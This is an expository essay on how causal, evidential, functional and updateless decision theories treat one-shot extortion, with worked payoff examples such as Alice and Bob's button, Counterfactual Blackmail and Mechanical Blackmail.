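# Refusing One-Shot Extortion: When a Known Refusal Removes the Reason to Threaten

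## One-shot extortion as a game and as a decision

Extortion is the attempt to get something from a person by threatening to harm him if he refuses. Kidnappers do this, as do criminals who lock a company's files with ransomware and demand payment for the key. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, consider a simplified version in which an extortioner and a victim deal with each other only once and nobody else learns what the victim does. This one-shot case is harder than ordinary extortion because the usual reason for refusing, that paying encourages more extortion, does not apply.

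A reader's comment on Nate Soares's essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, on the blog Minding Our Way, argues that an extortioner threatens because he expects payment. If he knows that the victim habitually ignores extortion, he has no reason to threaten, so he doesn't. In a sense, the refusal influences a decision made before it. According to the comment, an agent following causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by its effects alone, cannot use this strategy and always gives in to one-shot extortion. The comment adds that the strategy works only if the extortioner's decision to threaten depends on his chance of success.

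### The game and its payoffs

The extortioner moves first and chooses whether to threaten. If he threatens, the victim pays or refuses. If the victim refuses, the extortioner carries out the threat or drops it.

Four amounts determine the payoffs to the victim and the extortioner. The demand, D, is what the victim loses and the extortioner gains if the victim pays. The harm, H, is what the victim loses if the extortioner carries out the threat. H is larger than D, since otherwise the victim would have no reason to pay. The extortioner loses K by making the threat, whatever happens next, and a further C if he carries it out.

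Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Here D is 1,000, H is 10,000, C is 500 and K is zero.

| Outcome | Extortioner's gain | Victim's gain | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
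|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Threat, victim pays | D − K | −D | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Threat, victim refuses, extortioner carries it out | −C − K | −H | $9,500 | $0 |
| Threat, victim refuses, extortioner lets it drop | −K | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Baumann says in a companion piece, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, that he leaves K out for simplicity. K covers burdens such as the time a threat may take to prepare or the damage it may do to the threatener's reputation. He adds that a high K makes extortion less attractive but may also lead those who still practise it to make larger threats and demands.

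### When a threat pays

Suppose that the extortioner always punishes refusal, and let q be the probability that the victim pays. The extortioner then gains D with probability q, loses C with probability 1 − q, and loses K in any case. Threatening beats doing nothing when

qD − (1 − q)C − K > 0.

Collecting the terms in q gives q(C + D) > C + K, and so

q > (C + K) / (C + D).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability of payment, above which a threat is profitable for the extortioner. For Alice it is 500 / 1,500, or one third. At that probability, her expected gain from payment and her expected loss from pressing the button are both about $333. If she is certain that Bob will refuse, q is zero and she expects to lose $500 by threatening.

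The harm H does not appear in the formula and matters to the extortioner only insofar as a more frightening threat makes payment more likely. The break-even probability depends on the cost of carrying out the threat relative to the demand. If Alice's button destroyed $5,000 of her own money, a variant that Baumann also considers, she would need Bob to pay with a probability above five sixths. The break-even probability also rises with K, the cost of making the threat. If K is $100, the original one third becomes two fifths, and once K reaches D, no probability of payment is high enough.

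Retaliation works by raising C, Alice's cost of carrying out the threat. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, the game is the same as one in which Bob has no button and pressing Alice's button costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The break-even rises from one third to five sevenths. This helps Bob only if Alice believes that he would press his button.

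Baumann works with three ratios and does not compute a break-even. The ratios are what the extortioner can gain divided by what he can lose (D/C, 2 for Alice), what the victim loses by paying divided by what he saves by it (D/(H − D), 1/9 for Bob), and the harm to the victim divided by the cost to the extortioner (H/C, 20). When K is zero, the first ratio determines the break-even, which is 1/(1 + D/C). His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. He does not derive this rule, and it is best to treat it as a heuristic. A demand of $9,000 fails his second test, and he calls it unreasonable, but a victim who is sure that refusal will cost him $10,000 still saves $1,000 by paying.

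### Credible threats

So far we have assumed that Alice punishes refusal. To determine whether she would, game theorists use backward induction. They start at the last move, work out what the player making it would do, and use that answer to reason back towards the first move.

Alice moves last. If Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, not even a reputation, since nobody is watching. If she cares only about her own money, she won't press it. Bob can work this out, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has nothing to gain by threatening and, if K is above zero, something to lose. Her threat is not credible, because a credible threat is one that would be carried out, by the extortioner or automatically, if the victim refused.

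When Alice has the last move, Bob can refuse without needing a special theory of rational choice. Suppose instead that she connects the button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop. Backward induction now starts with Bob, who must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000. He pays, and Alice, foreseeing this, sets the timer. The outcome is reversed even though the dollar payoffs are the same as before.

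The published problem closest to this is Counterfactual Blackmail, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). An artificial agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for a day, then activates unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher cannot stop the virus after deploying it, so he has no later decision about whether to carry out the threat.

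If both losses are exactly $150 million and K is zero, the researcher breaks even when the probability of payment is 150 / 250, or three fifths. Soares and Fallenstein make him cautious, so he deploys the virus only when he is quite sure of payment. The case fails all three of Baumann's tests. The researcher risks more than he can gain, the agent saves only $50 million by paying $100 million, and the virus hurts both sides equally. Even so, the extortion succeeds against any agent that predictably pays. The three ratios leave out how well the researcher can predict the agent, which can evidently make up for poor payoffs.

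An extortioner without a timer or a virus has other ways to make an unprofitable threat credible. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge describes several in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), an article on coercion in contract law. One is to proceed in stages, like a loan shark who takes one finger at a time. Taking any one finger is a net loss to him, but it persuades the debtor that he will take the others. Another is to take on debts or commitments beforehand that would leave him worse off if he backed down. Making a threat can also change a person's feelings, so that he would lose face by not doing something he would otherwise never have wanted to do. Elhauge also lists reputation, but the one-shot case excludes it.

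Finally, a threat may work even when the victim thinks the extortioner will very probably not carry it out. Elhauge's example is a gun to the head and a 1 percent chance that the person holding it is deranged enough to fire. For Bob, paying costs $1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of $10,000 times the chance that Alice presses the button, so he does better to pay if he thinks that chance is above one in ten.

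Every theory discussed below can recommend refusing an empty threat. The dispute about one-shot extortion is therefore about threats that take effect automatically or that the extortioner has somehow bound himself to carry out.

### Extortion, trade and warning

Once Alice's timer is running, she and Bob both prefer any payment between nothing and $10,000 to the destruction of Bob's money. Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that these payoffs have the same structure as those of two traders haggling over a gain from trade. Refusing all trade would be a disaster, so anyone who recommends refusing extortion must be able to say which offers count as extortion.

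One way to distinguish extortion from trade is to put conditions on the game tree. The victim's payment must be the best outcome for the extortioner, or the threat has no point. Paying must leave the victim worse off than the default, which is what happens if nobody threatens anybody. Carrying out the threat must leave the extortioner worse off than both the default and letting the matter drop. These conditions define a threat, but traders also make threats, typically to walk away. Extortion further requires that the victim end up worse off than the default if he refuses and the extortioner carries out the threat. Bob's case meets this condition because he loses everything if the button is pressed, while a buyer whose seller walks away is back where he started.

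Whether a threat counts as extortion depends on the default, and people disagree about defaults. When a company in a declining industry wants to cut wages, the union's default is the customary wage and management's is a profitable company. Each side can then describe the other's threat as extortion and its own as a refusal to be exploited. Baumann suggests that the default might be what a person would have done if he were pursuing only his own interest, but concedes that this notion is vague. On this reading, laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency would count as extortion if a pure egoist would not have helped, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

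By Elhauge's sharper baseline, a threat is contrived if the threatened action would not have occurred had no threat been possible. If the action would have occurred anyway, the threat is an uncontrived warning. Preventing a contrived threat helps the recipient a great deal because it also prevents the harm, whereas silencing a warning does him no good because the harm still arrives, only unannounced. A contrived threat can still be credible. Once Alice has set her timer, her threat is as credible as a threat can be, but she would never have set it if she could not threaten Bob. Elhauge contrasts his test with that of the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked whether the threatener, immediately before speaking, would have found the threatened action to be in his interest. By that standard, an extortioner could turn his threat into a warning by first giving himself a reason to carry it out.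 The one-shot puzzle is about committed extortioners, so Elhauge's baseline is the one to use here.

Decision theorists distinguish extortion from trade by how other people's expectations affect you. You are worse off if people expect you to pay extortioners, but better off if they expect you to pay your trading partners. If Alice expects Bob to refuse, she leaves him alone and he keeps his $10,000, but a shopkeeper who expects him to refuse won't serve him, and he goes without. This criterion shows why refusing to pay is attractive when facing extortion and foolish when trading, without appealing to fairness or custom.

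A mortgage lender would repossess the house of a borrower who doesn't pay even if he couldn't send a warning first, because he wants his money back. In the notation of the game, his C is below zero. His demand to pay or lose the house sounds like extortion, but a borrower who resolves to ignore it does not deter him and loses the house. An extortioner who has deliberately given himself an interest in doing harm is different, since his C is low only because he hoped to be paid.

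The expectations criterion gives no clear verdict on an extortioner who threatens everyone regardless of the chance of success, as some ransomware gangs perhaps do, because his expectations about any particular victim don't affect his decision to threaten. Elhauge's test still gives a clear verdict, because he would have no reason to do the harm if he could not threaten it.

### Four decision theories

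It remains to say what it means for a theory of rational choice to recommend paying or refusing. All the theories in question tell the agent to maximise expected utility. He takes each act open to him, weights the value of every possible outcome by how probable it would be if he performed the act, and chooses the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the total as

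Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o),

where a is the act, o runs over the outcomes, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and x is everything the agent has observed. The theories disagree about the hooked arrow, that is, about how to work out what would happen if the agent did a.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the arrow stands for ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes he has learned that he does a, along with everything else he has observed, and asks what he should then expect. The best act is the one that would be the best news. This has odd consequences when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 and nothing else had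 changed, she would have been poorer.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, evaluates an act only by what it would cause. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, the agent draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, cuts the arrows leading into the act, sets the act to *a*, and recomputes only what lies downstream. In the extortion game, the extortioner's decision to threaten lies upstream of the victim's reply, so CDT holds it fixed when comparing paying with refusing.

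In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results wherever it is computed. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if Alice predicted Bob by going through his reasoning step by step, his decision procedure had already run once in her head before she decided to threaten him. FDT lets that earlier run vary with his present choice, whereas CDT keeps it fixed. The theory's weak point is that the agent needs a graph of which things in the world depend on the output of his decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working this out from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

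Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Soares and Fallenstein trace to a proposal by Wei Dai in 2009, combines this idea about logical dependence with a second one about timing. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing he might observe, and he judges the policies as they looked before he had observed anything. He then does what the best policy prescribes for his situation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also has the agent choose among policies, which narrows the gap between the two theories. Bob can adopt a policy of paying if Alice threatens or of refusing if she does. UDT has him compare these policies as though he did not yet know whether she would threaten, even when the timer is already running.

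## The case for paying: why causal decision theory gives in

Suppose that Alice has set her timer and sent Bob her demand. Bob may wish he were known for never paying, but Alice has already acted on whatever she believed about him. He can now lose $1,000 by paying or $10,000 by refusing. A causal decision theorist would pay, because paying leaves Bob $9,000 better off and refusing can no longer prevent the threat.

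### The rule for paying

The victim has now observed the threat, and CDT holds it fixed. It has probability 1 whether he pays or refuses, so the branch of the game in which nobody threatens him drops out of the expected-utility sum. One unknown remains, the probability r that the extortioner punishes a refusal. Paying costs D for certain. Refusing costs H with probability r and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is rH. CDT therefore recommends paying when rH > D, that is, when

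r > D / H.

For Bob the threshold is one tenth, and the timer makes r equal to 1, so CDT recommends paying. In Counterfactual Blackmail the threshold is two thirds, but r is again 1 because nobody can recall the virus, so CDT still recommends paying.

The rule is older than the dispute between decision theories. The economist Daniel Ellsberg presented it in public lectures in Boston in 1959 and called the threshold the critical risk. In the first lecture, he described a grey-haired woman who passed a New York bank teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face. The teller gave her $3,420. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman sets the teller's losses at 0 if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she punishes him. The critical risk is then 20 / 100, or one in five. The numbers are illustrative, but the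 losses must come in this order in any case of extortion.

The extortioner has to convince the victim that r is above the threshold. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observes that this is hard because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, and the victim knows it. Ellsberg lists four remedies: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational or, like Hitler, being irrational. All of them raise r. An extortioner can also lower the threshold by demanding less or threatening something worse. Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic, since the victim goes by his own estimates of the payoffs and risks.

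The inequality also limits what an extortioner can get. A causal victim pays any demand below rH, so if Alice knows that Bob follows CDT, she has no reason to stop at $1,000 when he would pay $9,999 with the timer running. A causal decision theorist can accept this. Bob is unlucky that Alice has a button and knows how he thinks, but that gives him no reason to choose the larger of the two losses still open to him.

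The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same argument in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a demand for $1. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent that by paying a blackmailer once. Schwarz thinks it obvious that you should pay. FDT recommends refusing, because a person who doesn't pay would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin were as bad for you as losing $1 million, the critical risk would be one in a million, so you should pay even if you were nearly certain that the blackmailer was bluffing.

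Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, so even someone who follows FDT might be blackmailed. The victim is also certain never to face a similar situation again, which removes any value that refusing might have as a signal. With those conditions, the example isolates the causal argument well but doesn't prove it, as Schwarz concedes. He finds refusal insane, the defenders of FDT find payment irrational, and neither side can establish its judgement from neutral premises.

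Causal decision theorists accept that it would be useful to be the sort of person who refuses. In another of Schwarz's cases, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer. Paying is better for him, and because Stormy knows this, she blackmails him. If she knew that he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists usually conclude that Donald would be better off if he were irrational, not that refusing would be rational. Stormy needs no timer, because Donald would reveal his own secret by exposing her. If he could refuse quietly, she would have to decide whether to publish, and r might be much lower.

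### Threats and reports that a causal victim ignores

CDT recommends refusing one-shot extortion whenever r is below D / H. If Alice has no timer and cares only about her own money, r is zero and Bob should refuse even a demand for one dollar. A reader therefore overstated the case when commenting, under a copy of Soares's essay on the forum LessWrong, that a CDT agent always gives in to one-shot extortion.

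The rule also assumes that paying buys safety, which it may not. An extortioner who holds a secret can take the money and publish anyway. Let s be the probability that the harm comes even if the victim pays. Paying then costs D + sH and refusing costs rH, so paying is better only when

(r − s)H > D.

A victim who follows causal decision theory values a payment by how much the payment itself lowers the expected harm. Suppose publication would cost him $10,000, and he puts the chance of it at 95 percent if he refuses and 90 percent if he pays. Paying lowers the chance by five percentage points, which is worth $500 to him, so he should turn down a demand for $1,000 even though he is almost sure the extortioner will publish if he refuses.

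In a problem called XOR Blackmail, paying doesn't lower the chance of harm. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true.) The letter explains this arrangement, and the homeowner has just opened it.

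If she follows EDT, she asks what she should expect given each act. If she gets the letter and pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. Knowing herself well doesn't help, because she pays even if she is already sure that she will.

If she follows CDT, she reasons that the termites were either there or not before the predictor wrote to her. Let t be her current probability of termites. Paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000 and refusing costs 1,000,000t, so she refuses whatever t is. Both theories can use the inequality above, but with different probabilities. For EDT, r and s are the chances of termites conditional on refusing and on paying, which are 1 and 0. For CDT, they are the chances of termites that would result from refusing and from paying, which are equal, so r − s is zero.

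CDT gives the better advice in this case. Soares and Fallenstein, who devised the problem, have an earlier version with more striking figures. A stock-trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the message wants $100 million. An agent that refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. An agent that pays has the same chance of a scandal but gets the message whenever there is no scandal. Its expected loss is the same $0.6 million plus 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million.

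XOR Blackmail is not extortion, despite its name, because the termites would do the same damage if the predictor had never sent his letter. A causal agent's refusal to pay in this case is therefore no evidence that it could resist a committed extortioner. In Mechanical Blackmail, where a running program will publish a secret unless the victim pays, paying prevents the harm, and CDT and EDT both recommend it.

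### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

A causal victim can refuse even a credible threat if his refusal has good enough effects later. The one-shot case excludes such effects, but they show how much depends on that condition. Suppose that refusing today would deter n later extortioners, each of whom would otherwise get D from the victim. Refusing costs him rH − D more than paying and saves him nD, so it is worthwhile when

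(n + 1)D > rH.

A victim with Bob's stakes who is certain he will be punished for refusing, and who can earn his money back between threats, should refuse if doing so would deter ten later demands.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this reasoning can fail. In his chain-store paradox, a chain has branches in 20 towns, and a competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and he earns 1. If he enters, the chain can either tolerate him, so that both earn 2, or fight him with aggressive prices, so that both earn nothing. The chain is in much the same position as a victim of extortion, because it loses 3 by tolerating an entrant and 5 by fighting him. The entrant gains 1 if the chain tolerates him and loses 1 if it fights, so entering is worthwhile if he thinks the chain is more likely to tolerate him than to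 fight.

Common sense suggests fighting early entrants to frighten off the rest. If the chain frightens off the first 17 and tolerates the last three, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. If ten of the 17 enter anyway and the chain fights them all, it still earns 41. Backward induction instead leads the chain to tolerate every entrant. In the last town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it tolerates the entrant, who foresees this and enters. A fight in the nineteenth town cannot change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Every competitor enters, and the chain earns 40.

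Selten thought deterrence irrational by the standards of game theory but acceptable by the standards people actually use. Another solution is to assume that the competitors are unsure of the chain's preferences. If they think there is even a small chance that it enjoys fighting, a fight in the early towns can convince the remaining competitors that this is more likely, which can make fighting profitable even for a chain that doesn't enjoy it. Reputation depends on some doubt of this kind. If everyone knows that a victim is a causal reasoner with ordinary preferences, and the number of extortioners is fixed and known, he pays each of them just as he would pay one.

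### Binding oneself before the threat

A victim who can bind himself before the extortioner decides is in a better position. Suppose Bob signs a contract that makes it impossible for him to pay, and Alice reads it before she sets the timer. She now expects to lose $500 if she threatens him, so she leaves him alone. Because Bob signs before Alice decides, his signature can causally affect her decision, and CDT counts that effect. If Bob would otherwise be certain to face the threat and pay, the contract saves him $1,000, and CDT recommends buying it at any lower price. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that agents following CDT or EDT would pay for a binding commitment to refuse if they could make it before Mechanical Blackmail begins.

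Schelling described a related device, handing the decision to somebody else, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An extortioner may hire thugs and sadists to collect his money because they will do things that he might shrink from once the threat had failed. Schelling thought it could be rational to choose irrational agents, just as it could be rational to destroy one's own rationality to deter a threat that relied on it. A victim can use the same device by giving control of his money to a trustee who hates extortioners and would rather see it destroyed than pay them. The trustee protects Bob only if Alice knows about him and Bob can't dismiss him. Once the timer was running, Bob would want to dismiss him for the same reason he would want to pay.

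Building an artificial agent is similar to choosing a trustee. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT recommends building agents that refuse, even though it recommends that anyone already facing the demand pay.

### A victim too proud to pay

Schwarz would leave the decision with the victim and change what he wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is simply the outcome he prefers, and CDT recommends it. Let V be the value that a victim puts on not submitting. Paying now costs him D + V, so he refuses when

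V > rH − D.

For Bob, with the timer running, V would have to be more than $9,000. An extortioner who knows of such pride has no reason to threaten, and Schwarz says that CDT agents with a vengeful streak, like FDT agents, rarely face blackmail. He also uses the point to answer an objection from evolution, that situations like Donald's have arisen often enough that natural selection might seem to favour creatures that refuse. He replies that selection could have produced such creatures by giving them pride or a concern for others, without changing how they reason from their desires to their acts. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for a fuller account.

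This plausibly explains why people refuse, but such pride has a limit. If V is $9,500, the victim refuses to pay $1,000 under a threat of $10,000 in damage but pays it under a threat of $20,000. Pride also changes the problem, because a man who minds submitting more than ruin doesn't regard payment as the smaller loss, and refusal was puzzling only because D was smaller than H. A victim who cares only about money, and can't make himself proud while the timer runs, still has no reason to refuse under CDT.

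### When the extortioner already has the source code

Binding oneself helps only if it affects the extortioner's decision. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case, the Retro Blackmail problem, in which a causal agent can bind itself before the threat but declines. It has the same virus, stakes and cautious researcher as Counterfactual Blackmail, but here the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from a copy of its original source code. After he obtains the code, but before he decides about the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will refuse. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether an agent that started from that code would do so.

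The agent would do well to be one that binds itself to refuse, because the researcher could then work this out from the original code and would not deploy the virus. But CDT considers only what the agent's choice can cause. The researcher's prediction depends on what the copy does when he analyses it, and nothing the agent does now causally affects the copy. The agent must therefore treat the copy's choice as already fixed, though unknown.

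| | Copy binds itself, so no virus | Copy does not, so the researcher deploys the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binds itself | 0 | −$150 million |
| Agent does not | 0 | −$100 million |

If the copy binds itself not to pay, the agent is safe whether or not it does the same. If the copy doesn't, the researcher will deploy the virus, and an agent that can still pay will save $50 million by doing so. Binding itself therefore never helps the agent and may leave it much worse off, so it declines. The copy starts from the same code and declines for the same reason, so the researcher deploys the virus and the agent pays.

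An earlier opportunity to commit to refusing would not help. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would decline to bind itself even before the researcher had obtained the code, because he will analyse the original program, which no later change can alter. The agent would bind itself against an extortioner who was going to read its current code. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, Soares says more generally that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do well in problems of this kind that lie in its future, but not in those that began in its past. A person could perhaps be in the same position if an old friend turned extortioner and predicted, from what he remembered of the victim's character, whether the victim would since have committed himself to refusing.

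The agent might even pay to remain able to give in. Suppose somebody is about to install the commitment to refuse as a patch. If the agent thinks the copy would avoid the patch with probability u, then the agent values avoiding it at 50u million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein point out in a footnote that u could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. In that case the agent would be willing to pay $49 million to prevent the patch. It would then expect to pay the researcher $100 million as well, for a total loss of $149 million, which is still less than the $150 million it would expect to lose by refusing.

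## The case for refusing: choosing a policy before the threat

The case for refusing starts from what extortioners expect. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher takes $100 million from an agent he would have left alone if he had expected it to refuse. Alice likewise chose Bob and set her timer because she expected him to pay.

1. An extortioner threatens a victim only if he expects the victim to pay.
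2. His expectation tracks the victim's policy. He expects payment from a victim whose policy is to pay and refusal from one whose policy is to refuse.
3. So a victim whose policy is to refuse receives no threat and loses nothing, while a victim whose policy is to pay receives a threat and loses D.
4. A rational victim does what the best policy prescribes, even after a threat has arrived.
5. So a rational victim refuses.

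Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about extortioners. Alice breaks even when the probability of payment is one third, so the claims require only that she estimate that probability to be above one third if Bob's policy is to pay and below one third if his policy is to refuse. Step 3 follows from these claims.

Step 4 is a claim about rationality, and no fact about extortioners could establish it. A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps and still pay. Schwarz, for instance, agrees that Stormy would leave a more stubborn Donald alone, but denies that Donald should therefore refuse once she has approached him.

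A policy is what the victim would actually do if threatened, whatever he says beforehand. If Bob announces that he never pays but would give in once the timer was running, his policy is to pay, and an extortioner who can predict this will threaten him.

### Counterfactual Blackmail, policy by policy

The agent in Counterfactual Blackmail may find that the researcher has deployed the virus, or it may have an ordinary trading day. In either case it can wire him $100 million or keep the money, which makes four policies. Two of them have the agent send the money when nobody has asked for it, so we can drop them.

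| Policy if the virus is deployed | Researcher's prediction | Researcher's choice | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The agent will pay | Deploys the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse | The agent will refuse | Does not deploy it | Nothing |

Refusing is the better policy by $100 million. A causal agent that has seen the virus pays, because it compares losing $100 million by paying with losing $150 million by refusing. Its arithmetic is correct, but an agent would lose $150 million only if it refused after the virus was deployed. This never happens, because the researcher predicts perfectly and deploys the virus only when he expects payment.

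Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for choosing between policies. One available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation, as a causal agent does. Judged in advance, an agent that chooses the best policy therefore never does worse than a causal agent. The two usually behave alike, but they differ here because what the agent observes depends on how it would respond. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent acts as though it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or exists only in the researcher's prediction.

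Updateless decision theory turns this way of choosing into a procedure. Dai (2009) proposed the original version in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Any program that runs S, or a logically equivalent algorithm, on that input will get the same output. Dai treats the world as a program that contains S, and has S choose the output that makes the whole program run best.

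Here is Counterfactual Blackmail as a program of this kind:

```
if predict(S, "virus deployed") == "pay":
    deploy the virus
    if S("virus deployed") == "pay":
        loss = $100 million
    else:
        loss = $150 million
else:
    loss = 0
```

S appears in the researcher's prediction and again in the agent's response. Because the researcher is accurate, both places give the same answer, so the line with the $150 million never runs. If S returns "pay", the loss is $100 million. If it returns "refuse", the program skips to the last line and the loss is zero.

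An ordinary Bayesian agent that saw the virus would give the last line a probability of zero and leave it out of the calculation. Dai's algorithm, however, ignores a part of the world only if that part neither runs S on the present input nor depends logically on what S returns. Whether the program reaches the last line depends on what S returns, so S includes that line in its calculation even when its input is "virus deployed".

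Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version, which draws on a correction by Dai. Before looking at any input, the agent considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is how probable the agent thinks that history would be if it implemented f. It selects the mapping with the highest total and, when an input arrives, looks up the answer. In Counterfactual Blackmail, both versions refuse, because only the response to the virus makes a difference.

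### Mechanical Blackmail with the letter in hand

Functional decision theory gives the same answer by different reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem called Mechanical Blackmail. An extortioner has information that incriminates both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program starts, he cannot stop it, and only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours will. The program sends her a letter explaining this as soon as it starts.

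The extortioner predicts the victim's behavior perfectly, and he runs the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter. He needs to predict accurately because, to break even, the probability of payment must be 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or about 99.9 percent. An extortioner who was only 99 percent sure of payment would expect to lose about $9,000.

Suppose that the victim has the letter. Let V be the value of the outcome to her and let E stand for its expectation. For each act a, the three theories tell her to compute:

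- EDT: E(V | Obs = letter, Act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = letter)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, letter) = a))

The "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a variable and recomputing the variables that depend on it. P is the victim's probability distribution, and G is her graph of which variables depend on which.

Causal decision theory (CDT) compares the outcomes of her possible physical acts while holding fixed the extortioner's earlier decision to run the program, so paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000.

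EDT gives the same figures. In XOR Blackmail, an evidential reasoner doesn't know whether she has termites and treats paying as evidence that she doesn't. Here, she already knows from the letter that the program is running. A perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who will refuse, so the combination of letter and refusal has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT ignores acts with probability zero, which leaves paying as the only option. If the extortioner can err even slightly, refusal is possible again, but it means that he made a mistake and the secret will come out, so she still pays.

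FDT has her set the output of her decision procedure when its input is the letter. The extortioner's prediction depends on that output, so it changes too. She compares two hypotheticals:

- Her procedure outputs "pay". The extortioner predicts this and almost certainly runs the program. She receives the letter, pays, and loses $1,000.
- Her procedure outputs "refuse". She would almost certainly lose $1,000,000 if the letter came, but the extortioner predicts her refusal and almost certainly never sends it. She loses nothing.

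| Theory | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, if she considers it | Pay |
| FDT | −$1,000 | 0 | Refuse |

The difference comes from how the formulas treat the letter. CDT and EDT condition on it, so every outcome they consider includes it. FDT treats it as an input to the function. The input determines which output the victim is choosing, but when FDT considers what happens if she refuses, that hypothetical can still be one in which no letter came.

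Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT gives her no reason to switch to CDT when the letter arrives. If her procedure included that switch, she would pay, and an extortioner who could predict this would be tempted to threaten her.

### What "retroactively" means

The victim is protected by a fact about how she would respond to a threat, and that fact is already true when the extortioner decides whether to make one. Suppose he decides on Monday and she would refuse on Tuesday. Because she would refuse, he makes no threat, so on Tuesday she has nothing to refuse. Her protection therefore doesn't depend on a refusal on Tuesday retroactively preventing a threat on Monday.

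The victim's decision procedure links the two days. On Monday, the extortioner works through it to see what she would do with the letter. If he sends the letter, she works through the same procedure on Tuesday. The results match for the same reason that two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. No signal goes back in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that someone following FDT can understand modern physics and will tell you that this is impossible.

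Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculation, because she would have written something else if the result had been different. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

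The termites in XOR Blackmail don't compute anything, so their presence doesn't depend on the homeowner's reasoning. FDT, like CDT, therefore recommends that she keep her money. An extortioner who models his victim computes what she would do, so FDT treats him differently from the termites.

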